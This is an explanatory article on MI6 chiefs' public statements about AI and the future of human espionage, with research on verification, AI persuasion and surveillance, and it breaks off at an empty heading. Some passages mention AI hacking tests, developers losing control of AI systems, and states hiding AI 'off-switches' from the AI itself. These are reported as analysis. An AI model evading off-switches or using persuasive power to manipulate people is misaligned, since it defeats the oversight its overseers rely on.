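# MI6 chiefs on AI and the future of human espionage, 2023 to 2025

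## What does MI6 do, and why do its chiefs speak in public about AI?

MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), is Britain's foreign intelligence agency. Its officers persuade people in other countries to pass them secrets. Since 2021 two of its chiefs have talked in public about what artificial intelligence (AI) means for this work. Sir Richard Moore, who led the service from October 2020 until the autumn of 2025, argued in Prague in 2023 that AI would make human spies more valuable. His successor, Blaise Metreweli, warned an audience in Doha on 5 December 2026 of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, according to AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

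### Officers, agents and the three services

In ordinary speech a spy is anyone who works for a spy agency. MI6 uses narrower words. An intelligence officer is an employee of the service who recruits agents and then "runs" them, which means meeting them, directing them and keeping them safe. An agent is the person with access to the secrets, nearly always a foreigner, who agrees to help. (The "AI agents" of the computing world, programs that carry out tasks on their own, share only the name.)

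Sir Alex Younger, Moore's predecessor, used his *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage* (2018) to describe his start as an officer. His superiors gave him a blank sheet of paper and told him to penetrate an organisation bent on genocide in the Western Balkans. He travelled, often under a false identity, and spent many nights drinking obscure homemade alcohol as he worked out what each side intended and built the secret relationships that London needed.

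Sir John Sawers, chief in 2010, explained how MI6 handles an agent's information in a speech transcribed in Pro Rhetoric's *What value do we get from secrecy*. MI6 puts the information into a report that describes the source only in general terms. Officials then weigh the report against everything else they have. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, plays a large part in this. Sawers warned that a report can be wrong even when a trusted agent is sure of it, and cited the Butler Review, the official inquiry into the intelligence behind the Iraq war, as a reminder. Ministers set the questions MI6 tries to answer. The Foreign Secretary must approve any operation that needs legal authorisation or carries political risk, and sometimes refuses.

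Information that comes from people in this way is called human intelligence, or HUMINT. MI6 has two sister agencies. GCHQ produces intelligence from communications and leads on cyber threats, and MI5 works inside the United Kingdom against terrorism and other dangers. Sawers gave an example of how the three work together. An agent abroad warns of a planned attack, and MI6 has to meet that agent quickly and securely to understand what he knows. GCHQ looks for other signs of the plot, and MI5 and the police act on the intelligence at home.

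Intelligence can also be open-source, meaning it comes from material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news reports, company records, commercial satellite images and social media posts. AI has made that material far easier to search, which is why people began to ask whether a service that gathers secrets from people was still needed. Moore addressed the question in Prague.

The chief of MI6 is known as C. The first chief, Sir Mansfield Cumming, signed his correspondence with the letter, as Thomas Joscelyn recounts in The Dispatch's *The Intelligence Community Must Work to Gain the Public's Trust* (2021). C runs the service's operations, answers to the Foreign Secretary and is its only publicly named member, according to the UK government's 2025 press release announcing Metreweli's promotion, *First ever female MI6 chief appointed*. Until then she was Q, the director general for technology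 and innovation, a title the public knows from the gadget-maker in the James Bond films.

### From denial to public speeches

MI6 dates from 1909, but British governments would not confirm its existence for most of the following century. Sources differ on when this changed. *AI won't replace human spies* (2023), an Associated Press report published by TRT World, gives the year as 1992, while Sawers said 1994, according to Pro Rhetoric's transcript. John Major's government acknowledged the service in 1992, and Parliament gave it a legal footing two years later in the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, which came fully into force on 15 December of that year. The act begins by stating that there "shall continue to be" a Secret Intelligence Service, which acknowledged that the service already existed.

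In 2010 Sawers, then chief of MI6, gave what he believed was the first public speech by a serving chief. He was well placed to know, and any earlier speech would have had to come after 1992, because the government did not acknowledge the service until then.

Sawers spoke mainly about legitimacy. Critics were accusing the British agencies of having been too close to torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an inquiry was coming. He wanted to show that ministers, judges and a parliamentary committee kept MI6 within the law. Eight years later, Younger told students at St Andrews, "I am a spy. And less is more." It was only his second public speech in four years. He wanted recruits, and he thought the public knew more myths about MI6 than facts. He also said that human intelligence would become even more important in an era of AI. Moore made headlines with the same argument in July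 2023, more than four years after Younger's speech, which predates the chatbots that later seemed to prompt the argument.

Moore spoke in public more often. In April 2021 he gave the first broadcast interview by a serving C, and he ran a Twitter account under his own title. Dan Lomas, an intelligence historian, lists these firsts in *'More Open to Stay Secret'* (2021), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Moore justified this openness by saying that MI6 must "be more open to stay secret".

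Moore explained the reasoning in his farewell address in Istanbul, which the government published as *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*. MI6 has to hide its agents and how it runs them. That now takes fast-changing technology, and much of the expertise is in companies and universities. People there will not work with a service they know nothing about, so MI6 has to introduce itself. His second reason, closer to the one Sawers gave, was that an unusual organisation has to earn public trust to keep its "licence to operate". He used the phrase again after he retired, at a Vanderbilt University event that The Vanderbilt Hustler (2026) reported.

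The second reason is harder to satisfy with speeches. Lomas cites a YouGov poll in which 58% of respondents had a great deal of trust or some trust in the agencies, while 23% had little or none. He also notes that Britons have little understanding of what the agencies do, so many were trusting agencies they knew little about. Speeches by the chief give them the service's own account of itself.

### The speech of 30 November 2021

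Moore gave his first speech as chief on 30 November 2021 at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. In Istanbul four years later, he mistakenly said he had given it at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), another London think tank. The BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief* names the IISS as the venue, as do other press reports from that week. The strongest evidence is a photograph on RUSI's own website of Moore speaking at the IISS on that date, since RUSI would hardly have credited another institute with a speech it had hosted.

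Most of the speech surveyed threats. Moore listed a "big 4" of China, Russia, Iran and international terrorism, and described technology as a challenge that cut across all of them. He called adapting to the rise of China MI6's single greatest priority. He mentioned AI only alongside other technologies. Adversaries, he said, were "pouring money and ambition into mastering artificial intelligence, quantum computing and synthetic biology", because mastery would give them leverage. DW quoted him as saying that, by some assessments, the next ten years could bring more technological progress than the last century, with an effect as disruptive as the industrial revolution.

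The Associated Press later summarised this as an accusation that the West was lagging behind its adversaries in AI. The sentence about money and ambition is milder. It establishes that rivals were investing and why, but gives no sums or ranking.

Moore said he was "paid to look at the threat side of the ledger", in the version that The Cyber Post printed. The new discoveries had many benefits, he said, but other people could describe those. Intelligence targets now had online lives and Chinese-made surveillance equipment was in use around the world, so there was "no longer such a thing as an analogue intelligence operation". An officer who wanted to meet an agent unseen needed data, tools for handling it and colleagues who could use it to understand people.

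"Unlike Q in the Bond movies, we cannot do it all in-house," Moore said. He argued that MI6 could not match the scale of the global technology industry and should ask for its help. MI6 would do this through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government fund that backs companies whose products have both commercial and security uses. The service would use the fund to open up its "mission problems" to people who would not normally work with it. In the extracts that HSToday published, Moore calls this a "sea-change" in the culture of an organisation that had relied mainly on its own inventions. But the change had begun under Younger, who announced in 2018 that MI6 was using the same fund to form a new kind of partnership with technology firms and academics.

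The BBC pointed out that every outside partner is one more person who could leak, however thorough the vetting, and that hostile intelligence services would notice this new way into MI6. It still concluded that MI6 might have no choice but to work with outsiders.

This was exactly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, was then a subject for specialists. In the passages that HSToday and The Cyber Post reproduced, Moore treats AI as a technology that rival states might master first. He does not discuss in them whether it could replace an agent or slip out of human control, the subjects that brought MI6's chiefs into the news in 2023 and 2026.

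### Six speeches in five years

| Date | Speaker and place | Main subject | How much concerns AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2021 | Moore, London (IISS) | China, Russia, Iran, terrorism; opening MI6 to technology firms | One of three technologies he singled out |
| 19 July 2023 | Moore, Prague (British ambassador's residence) | Russia's war in Ukraine; the "human factor" in spying | More than a quarter |
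| 29 November 2024 | Moore, Paris (British Embassy) | The intelligence alliance with France; Ukraine | One sentence |
| 19 September 2025 | Moore, Istanbul | Farewell; Russia; a dark web portal for would-be agents | Three passing mentions |
| 15 December 2025 | Metreweli, London (MI6 headquarters) | Hostile states, Russia above all; human agency | One of several technologies within a broad theme |
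| 5 December 2026 | Metreweli, Doha (Doha Forum) | Russia's escalation in Europe; the dangers of AI | One of the two main subjects |

The last column does not rise steadily. AI took up a good part of *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, the Prague address. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was promoting international coordination on AI at the time, and Moore praised him for it. AI then almost disappeared from the speeches for two years. The attention it gets seems to depend as much on the occasion as on any change of mind at MI6.

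The best example is Moore's speech in Paris, which marked 120 years of the Entente Cordiale, the pact that ended the old rivalry between Britain and France. He shared the platform with Nicolas Lerner, head of the DGSE, the French foreign intelligence service. In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 29 November 2024*, Moore said he had never seen the world in a more dangerous state in 37 years in the profession. He accused Russia of a "staggeringly reckless" sabotage campaign in Europe and argued that Vladimir Putin would not stop at Ukraine if he succeeded there. He also said that the two services often ask which of them is better placed to pursue an opportunity, and that the better-placed one takes it on for the benefit of both.

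The speech mentions AI once. Moore said of MI6 and the DGSE, "We have shared our AI strategies," to understand the technology's potential and assess the threat it poses to free societies. So by late 2024 each service had an AI strategy and trusted the other enough to share it. Moore did not say what either strategy contained.

Metreweli gave her first speech as chief in the Chief's private dining room, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The evolving world of MI6*. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, she drew on her time as Q to describe how technology was reshaping conflict, trust and power. Almost a year later she spoke in Doha, which The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) counted as only her second set of public remarks as chief. There she presented AI as a danger in its own right, alongside Russia.

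### Audiences and omissions

MI6 chiefs speak partly to foreign intelligence services, which they can expect to study every line. Younger, for example, urged Russia not to underestimate British determination. The chiefs also speak to people who might spy for MI6. In Prague, Moore invited Russians appalled by the war to "join hands with us". In Istanbul, he launched Silent Courier, a dark web portal through which anyone with sensitive information on terrorism or hostile intelligence activity could contact MI6, and said that many of the service's best agents had been volunteers. People deciding whether to risk their lives for MI6 want to hear that human agents still matter despite AI, so a chief who doubted it would have good reason to keep quiet.

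The MI6 chief's 2024 speech in Paris reached allies directly, as Newsday reported that diplomats and intelligence officials made up the audience. Dan Sabbagh of the Guardian read the speech as close to a plea to Donald Trump, then weeks from returning to office, to keep supporting Ukraine (*MI6 chief*, 2024). In 2021, the chief had invited technology companies to work with MI6, and the British trade body techUK circulated the main points of that speech in *Human Intelligence in the Digital Age*.

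Ministers are part of the audience for these speeches and, in a sense, also co-sponsor them. Moore used his farewell to thank successive prime ministers for funding the agencies in hard times. The UK government's press release for Metreweli's first speech, *MI6 Chief says the "front line is everywhere" in first speech*, presents it as building on a recent speech by the Foreign Secretary. C is a senior official whose government has a policy on AI, so C's public remarks on the subject are unlikely to stray far from that policy.

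The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* limits what any chief may say in public. It requires C to have arrangements to ensure that MI6 discloses nothing except where its own functions, national security or the handling of serious crime require it. MI6 makes a stricter promise to its agents, whose names, Moore said in 2021, "will go with us to our graves". In Prague he described a woman who had penetrated German intelligence in Lisbon in 1944 and had since died at just over 100, but he gave only her codename, ECCLESIASTIC. Chiefs also cannot disclose secrets from partner services, because the service that first obtains a piece of intelligence controls who may see it.

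MI6 applies the same caution to software, because an adversary who knew which tools and data it relied on could try to evade them. Moore told his Prague audience that his teams were using AI and what they were using it against, but he did not name any systems.

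## Will AI replace human agents, as Moore denied in Prague?

Moore told his Prague audience on 19 July 2023 that some people had asked whether AI would put services like MI6 out of business by making information easy to get. He thought the opposite was likely. Euronews' *Human spies won’t be replaced by artificial intelligence, Britain’s MI6 chief says* (2023) carried the press version of his view, that AI would change espionage without removing the need for human spies.

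Moore said that agents' unique characteristics would become "still more significant". This is bolder than the headline claim that AI will not replace them, and harder to defend, because a technology can make people matter less without taking their jobs. He used the words "not replace" once, about the judgement of his officers, who were using AI to support it.

The word "spies" also covers two jobs, agent and officer, which AI threatens in different ways, and Moore's argument applies to both. MI6 may no longer need an agent inside a ministry to smuggle out files if an AI system can break into the ministry's computers and copy them. If the AI system instead persuades an official to smuggle the files out, MI6 still has its agent but may no longer need an officer to recruit one.

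### The argument in six claims

1. AI will make open information far easier to search, so the secrets it cannot find will be worth more. Moore pictured AI trawling an ocean of open material with nets, while an angler lands the secret with "a well-cast fly".
2. AI will also make fakes cheap and convincing, so accurate, verified reports from agents and technical operations will be worth more.
3. Agents do more than collect. An officer can direct them, they notice questions that nobody in London thought to ask, and they sometimes influence decisions inside a government or a terrorist group.
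4. People will increasingly define human intelligence as the things that machines cannot do, although machines will improve "with startling speed".
5. AI may come to predict human behaviour better than humans can.
6. Even then, a sense of common humanity will let one person confide in another, and the relationships on which MI6 depends will stay human.

Most of these are factual claims that events could prove wrong, but the one about definition is not. If human intelligence means whatever machines cannot do, then no machine will ever do it, however good machines become. But the work left for people could shrink until no government would pay for a service to do it, and Moore's aside about startling speed suggests that he expected some shrinkage.

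The claim about confiding is also partly true by definition, because a bond of common humanity requires two humans. MI6's position depends on a more testable claim, that a frightened official will hand over secrets, and keep doing so for years, only to another person.

### Secrets that AI cannot reach

Thomas Mulligan has developed Moore's economic point about scarce secrets more fully. Mulligan is a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and a former CIA case officer, the American term for an intelligence officer who runs agents. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) starts with how technology spreads. Only governments and rich companies could once encrypt their messages, but now anyone can download the software free. Satellite pictures have become widely available too. Mulligan expects AI to make most technical collection cheap and good in the same way. Once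 every rival can do it well, it gives nobody an edge, and the advantage shifts to whoever has something hard to copy, such as a well-placed agent.

He compares this to betting on horses. Experienced gamblers used to win by instinct and could tell when a horse was sick or slightly injured. In the 1980s newcomers with data and statistical models began to beat them. Today every serious gambler has the models and the odds already reflect them, so the remaining advantage increasingly comes from the kind of insight the earlier gamblers had.

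The reasoning is sound, but it concerns the value of one more report from an agent, not the value of all such reports together. Mulligan accepts this, and says his argument is compatible with a fall in the total supply of human intelligence and with AI producing better intelligence than people do. Agents could therefore become "more significant" in his sense while MI6 became a much smaller organisation, though few of Moore's listeners in Prague would have understood the claim that way.

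After he retired, Moore gave an example of what an agent adds when technical collection is already excellent. Intercepts from the heart of an enemy's communications can give "unparalleled, brilliant, real-time intelligence", he said in remarks that The Vanderbilt Hustler printed. But if a service also has somebody close to a senior general, it learns the context of the discussion. In this example the agent supplements the intercepts, which provide most of the intelligence.

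By 2026 AI was a tool for breaking into computers as well as for searching published material, the use Moore described. This weakens the fishing metaphor, which assumes that AI is limited to open sources. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, ran Anthropic's Mythos model through exercises that included a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI chose a long chain of steps because real attacks also involve many steps. If a model can carry out such a chain alone, a spy agency can attempt many more break-ins with the same staff.

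Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was calmer about the effect on national security. Manthorpe (2026), in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, quoted him in April 2026 as saying that the new models were "not finding new attacks" and were only exposing more vulnerabilities. Horne still wanted organisations to improve their defences with ten times the urgency. His distinction matters little for the value of a human agent, because attackers who can find more vulnerabilities don't need new kinds of attack.

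Easier hacking would make any secret stored in a file on a connected computer easier to steal, and agents have traditionally been useful largely because they could copy files. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, so the effect may not last. But easier hacking breaks the link Moore drew between abundant open information and valuable agents, because AI may make some closed information abundant too.

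Mulligan lists things that would remain out of AI's reach, including what foreign leaders intend and information on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to any outside network. Another, which did not exist in the Cold War, is how a state's "off-switches" for its AI systems work, since the designers would deliberately hide this from AI.

Moore's case is strongest on intentions. A president who has not made up his mind has no decision on file for a hacker to steal, though an aide may see which way he is leaning. Files can also mislead. Moore said in Istanbul that a telephone call from Vladimir Putin works on Kremlin officials like Pavlov's bell and makes them say whatever they think he wants to hear. A hacker who stole such a government's papers would get that flattery, while someone inside could explain which parts of it the officials believed. Moore's claim about scarcity is therefore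 much stronger for what people think and say in private than for what they store on a network.

### How much a verified report is worth

Moore's claim about fakes has some mathematical support. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a service receives 1,000 reports and checks each one with a test that passes 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. The last column shows a stricter test, which passes as many true reports but only about 0.5% of the false ones.

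| | Half of all reports are true | One in twenty is true | One in twenty is true, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports that pass | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False reports that pass | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 | 5 of 950 |
| Chance that a passed report is true | 90% | about 32% | 90% |

The original check is nine times as likely to pass a true report as a false one, so it multiplies the odds that a report is true by nine. Even odds become nine to one, or 90%. If only one report in twenty is true, the odds start at one to nineteen and the check raises them to nine to nineteen, or about 32%. To get back to nine to one, a check would have to multiply the odds by 171. The service has made no mistake in the middle column, but its old check is no longer good enough because there are so many more fakes.

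Moore was right that the ability to tell true from false becomes more valuable as fakes multiply. But this applies only to checks that almost never accept a falsehood as true, and a human source is not necessarily that reliable.

The best-known warning is Curveball, the codename of an Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Saddam Hussein's government had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. Nobody found the laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 Curveball told the Guardian that he had made them up. His case also shows a flaw in the simple arithmetic, which treats each report as independent. A fabricator who gets past the check once can supply many false reports, and each one may look more reliable because the service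 accepted the last.

Double agents are worse, because a hostile service helps them lie. Moore's Prague speech contains an example, though he told it for another reason. A photograph shows ECCLESIASTIC, MI6's wartime agent in Lisbon, taking pictures of what looked like a British Top Secret document, as part of a deception that fooled the German high command. To the Germans, she must have looked like the kind of human source Moore was recommending, with good access and documents to prove it.

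AI makes both kinds of deceit easier. Mulligan describes how an agent who has lost his access, or wants more money, could give a language model his colleagues' names, the structure of his office and his own past reports, and receive plausible intelligence in return. A careful agent could run the model on his own computer, where nobody would see the queries, and adapt the result to his officer's usual questions. Before AI, few people had the wit and stamina to keep up such a deception. Forging convincing photographs and documents also no longer requires the help of an intelligence agency.

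The problem is worst with volunteers. Mulligan agrees with Moore that many of the best agents volunteer, but adds that most people who do are deranged, lying, working for the other side or otherwise useless. MI6's Silent Courier portal will receive many such offers as text, which AI can fake more easily than anything else. Mulligan suggests letting an AI system handle the first contact, so that officers meet only the promising volunteers.

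AI might also help to catch liars. Mulligan cites a 2025 system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy by analysing their faces, eyes and head movements, though he doubts that it would do as well outside the laboratory. Suppose that it did, and was equally accurate for both groups. If only one report in twenty were true and every false report came from a liar, a report that passed would be only about 72% likely to be true. The system would also pass an honest agent who had been fooled, because it measures sincerity.

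A human source has a better chance of meeting the standard when the question is narrow. Mulligan imagines a country that hides its important telephone calls by generating ten fake calls for each real one, all of which sound real. Intercepts would then supply the words without revealing which calls took place. An agent in the right office might not know what anyone said, but could know that the minister was on the telephone at four o'clock. Two checks of the ordinary quality in the table above would together raise the one-in-twenty report's chance of being true to 81%, far higher than either would alone. This holds only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons, so an agent who read the same forged memo that the hackers stole would add nothing.

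Another point in Moore's favour is that floods of fake videos and posts do not by themselves make a tested agent less honest. If MI6 has known someone for fifteen years and has confirmed dozens of his reports, his next report is likely to be accurate, and fakes circulating elsewhere hardly change that. The premium that Moore predicted should go to agents like that, whom a service cannot produce quickly.

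### What agents do besides collect

Of Moore's claims, the one about what agents can do relies least on forecasts about AI. Software can now take instructions and raise questions its user had not considered, so these abilities are no longer unique to people. But software does not have a job in the ministry, as a human agent can. An official gets into the meeting because colleagues have known him for years, and he can argue there for one decision over another.

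Moore gave an example in Istanbul of what such access can bring, although it involved an organisation and he mentioned no individual agent. MI6 had built a relationship with HTS, a Syrian rebel group, a year or two before it overthrew Bashar al-Assad. That relationship opened the way for the British government to return to Syria within weeks of his fall. MI6 could have learned from better searches of published material that HTS was worth talking to, but people still had to build the relationship.

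Mulligan's case depends on people keeping some access to information worth stealing. He states this assumption openly and accepts that the fewer people have such access, the less human intelligence will be worth as a whole. If a hostile government handed its military planning to AI systems, an agent on the general staff would have less to report and less to influence. The future of MI6's work therefore depends partly on how other states use AI, which MI6 has little say in.

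For now AI is also creating secrets that people hold. Mulligan wants officers trained to recognise intelligence about chip supplies, the security of AI models and incidents in which developers lose control of a system. He thinks many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it, which makes them unusual targets for recruitment. Some would respond to the familiar appeal to help the West beat China. Others think AI could endanger humanity, so they would find that rivalry trivial and want to hear that the country recruiting them will develop AI more carefully.

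### Whether an officer's skill is safe

Moore conceded more about officers than about agents. Predicting people is a large part of an officer's job. Before approaching a potential agent, an officer has to judge whether that person is unhappy enough to listen, what would persuade them and whether they would panic afterwards. If AI comes to predict behaviour better than humans can, as Moore thought possible, it will be better than officers at much of this.

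AI already helps MI6 find potential agents. Freedman and Freedman (2026), in *How MI6 works*, asked Moore to compare the service he left with the one he had joined in the late 1980s. Its core had "not changed at all", he said, meaning that officers still find people inside a hostile state or on the edge of a terrorist group, get close to them and persuade them to help. But finding those people now depends on technology, of which AI is the latest kind. Officers once noted down candidates on paper cards, and the new tools let them "kiss fewer frogs", or go through fewer unsuitable candidates, before they find the right person.

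That leaves persuasion, where the evidence has moved quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared how well AI systems, ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship-level debaters and professional canvassers could change a stranger's opinion by typing. The experts could research their issues beforehand and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

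In the first two experiments, AI moved people's opinions by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with a control conversation. The elite debaters trailed it by 6 points. Coaching, which included practice against the same AI, reduced the gap to about 4 points. In a separate experiment, 19 canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers, trailed the AI by 5.9 points.

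AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, this advantage disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

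The data give little support to an objection an intelligence officer might raise, that recruitment works through listening and sympathy and that nobody betrays a country because of a list of facts. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones, and AI was 6 points more persuasive than they were.

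The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After talking with either AI or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. People also rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

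Other research has studied whether people will confide in a machine, which is the other half of the bond. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises experiments going back to 2000 in which people revealed more about themselves after a computer had "revealed" something first. The effect depended on whether the machine's disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate. Officers and their targets trade confidences in much the same way. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), some users of companion chatbots wrote about personal crises and suicidal thoughts. The study also found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, and the association was stronger among people who disclosed a lot. Its design cannot show whether using chatbots lowered well-being or unhappy people were more likely to seek them out.

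Moore's idea that confiding needs another person is wrong if taken literally, because people already tell machines things they may tell nobody else. But these are their own secrets, and telling them usually seems safe. An agent gives away somebody else's secrets, and Mulligan calls prison "the gentlest outcome" if the other side finds out.

The donors' situation was very different from a foreign official's. They had chosen to take part in a survey, and after about ten minutes of conversation they gave up pennies that the researchers had just handed them. A foreign official has been trained to suspect strangers who write to him, and he has to keep his nerve for years. The effects of the conversations also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was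 no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The experiments establish that human warmth and experience gave no advantage in a short exchange of text between strangers. Many recruitments begin this way, some with an anonymous message through a web portal, but the finding does not cover a relationship that officer and agent have built face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and their experiments did not test this.

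An agent must also believe the officer's promise to protect him, perhaps give him a new life abroad, and never reveal his name. Moore told a Vanderbilt audience in February 2026 that the "great mystique" of MI6 depends on agents' confidence that it will protect their identities and their work, according to Vanderbilt University's *Sir Richard Moore on Alliances, Intelligence* (2026). Yet much of that confidence is in the institution. Generations of officers helped to look after ECCLESIASTIC in her retirement, including officers who could not have known her in Lisbon. An agent who can trust a service whose staff keep changing could conceivably trust the same service when software writes its messages.

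Mulligan gives a reason to think that meetings in person will keep their value anyway. Listeners cannot separate the truth in a message from the persuasion, so as machines get better at persuasion, sensible listeners should let messages not delivered in person change their minds less. On this view, AI's success would push wary people back towards meeting face to face. People have not started behaving that way yet. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. An official whose life is at stake might be more careful than someone filling in a survey, but nobody has tested this, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

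Mulligan himself proposes that officers still meet agents in person, but with advice from AI. Before a meeting, an officer would give a secure model the agent's social media posts, past reports and recent political news. The model would suggest what to say, which objections to expect, where to meet and even what to wear. He thinks officers could already receive such advice through a hidden earpiece. If that became normal, the bond would still be between two people, but the officer would be working partly from a script.

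### Whether Moore was defending his own trade

Moore wanted to reassure would-be agents, and he ran an organisation whose budget, staff and reputation depend on human agents. He had reason to say that AI made agents more valuable, whether or not he believed it. Outsiders cannot check his record, because the successes that would support his claim are secret.

Sir John Sawers, chief of MI6 until 2014, said after leaving that the James Bond model was "completely over" and that the data analyst was now the most important person in an intelligence service. The Belfer Center's *Goodbye James Bond, hello big data* reported his remarks at Harvard. They are some evidence against the idea that every MI6 chief must praise field officers. However, Sawers valued analysts because they show an agency where its opportunities lie, and the agency still has to send someone to pursue them.

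Moore's self-interest affects how far to trust his word, but not whether his reasoning is sound. Anyone can check the arithmetic of false reports, and independent researchers have tested AI's powers of persuasion. His admission that machines might outdo people at prediction deserves more credit than the rest, because it went against the interests of his service. His confidence that the bond will "always" exist deserves less, because he gave no evidence that a listener could examine and it was the claim that MI6 most needed to be true.

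The objection also applies to Moore's allies. Mulligan is a former CIA officer who published his case in the CIA's own journal after the agency reviewed it for secrets. Moore no longer has a budget to defend, but he is still not neutral. He now advises the investment firm Sixth Street and the consultancy Teneo, according to London Speaker Bureau's *Sir Richard Moore*, and the bureau promotes him as the chief who refocused MI6 on "its core mission of human intelligence".

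### What Moore has said since Prague

Moore did not repeat the Prague claim about AI in his farewell address in Istanbul on 19 September 2025. He mentioned AI three times: as a field where a government fund backs British companies, as an area where China could play a useful part, and as a technology Metreweli had worked on as Q. He did recall the Prague speech, but for its appeal to disillusioned Russians.

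Moore still ended with human intelligence, a subject he said he came back to "again and again" for a reason. "We recruit and run clandestine agents," he said. "It's what we do." He said that because of those agents' bravery, British ministers very often know some of the other side's cards. He praised Metreweli for understanding how technology can "enable human espionage", a phrase that gives technology a supporting role. The speech was a farewell that also launched a recruitment portal, a poor occasion for speculating about AI, so the omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

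Since retiring, Moore has spoken about AI fairly often, though not always. He discussed its effect on intelligence work in a Cipher Brief (2026) podcast released on 24 February. The chapter list for Bloomberg's *Richard Moore Was Paid to Steal Secrets, Not Solve Mysteries*, his first broadcast interview after leaving MI6, includes China, Putin and Venezuela but has no chapter on AI.

Moore made his strongest remarks at a conference for risk managers, and Risk.net reported them in *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown*. He argued for holding back AI development while governments and businesses deal with models that are very good at hacking, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. He said OpenAI was in the same position and Chinese models would be too, so it was necessary to find a way of "slowing things down just enough". In Prague he had described AI as a tool for searching open sources that could not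 reach the most valuable secrets. Governments keep many of those secrets on the kind of computers he now feared AI could break into.

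## Does AI make it harder to run human agents?

Moore's Prague speech was about the value of agents. He did not say that they would become easier to recruit or protect, though listeners could easily have assumed so. A secret can become more valuable and also harder and more dangerous to obtain. If that happens, ministers will ask MI6 for more intelligence at a time when it is less able to provide it.

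William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote in *Spycraft and Statecraft* (2024) that because autocrats with small circles of advisers run China and Russia, learning what they intend is "both more important and more difficult than ever". Moore mentioned the difficulty only briefly. In Prague he said MI6 would have to keep adapting how it works, partly to counter the threats from AI. In Istanbul he described the change during his career as one "from an analogue world of multiple passports to now ubiquitous surveillance".

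### Ubiquitous technical surveillance

American agencies call the problem ubiquitous technical surveillance, or UTS. The US Justice Department's watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), gives a detailed account in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). The FBI works mainly inside the United States, but it has many of the same worries as MI6 because it runs secret informants and posts staff abroad.

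The FBI uses the term for gathering data on a large scale and analysing it to link people with objects, places or events. It sorts the data into five kinds:

- images from cameras, and physical surveillance
- signals from phones and other devices
- payment records
- travel records, such as hotel stays and border crossings
- online traces, including advertising data

Companies collect much of this for ordinary commercial reasons. A single record usually reveals little, and the danger to an agent comes from combining them. The Inspector General cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who, in 2015, could identify a cardholder 90% of the time from four transactions in supposedly anonymous data.

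Some people in the FBI and the CIA have called the threat "existential". The Inspector General did not think the FBI had treated it that way. A team of senior executives had listed the bureau's weaknesses but seemed to leave out many that its counterintelligence division had already found. Few of the people who needed advanced training received it. The FBI neither accepted nor rejected the Inspector General's four recommendations, but said it would act on them. The published report includes an appendix on what the CIA had learned about the problem, but the Inspector General blacked out all of it.

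The worst case in the public version comes from Mexico City. In 2018, during the FBI's investigation of the drug lord El Chapo, someone connected to his cartel told an FBI investigator that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched people going in and out of the US embassy and picked out an FBI official. The official's phone number was enough to get call records and the phone's location. The hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people they met. According to the investigator, the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and witnesses.

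Part of this account depends on the word of a person linked to the cartel. The events it describes took place four years before ChatGPT was released, so a criminal gang could apparently do all this without today's AI or the resources of a state.

AI can do surveillance work that once required many people. Mulligan points out that following a well-trained officer used to take several teams, vehicles and long waits, which only the most capable opponents could manage regularly. Security services that recorded everything still lacked the staff to look through it. AI can search the recordings and pick out the few events that a person should review, so more countries can carry out this kind of surveillance.

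### Finding and recruiting an agent

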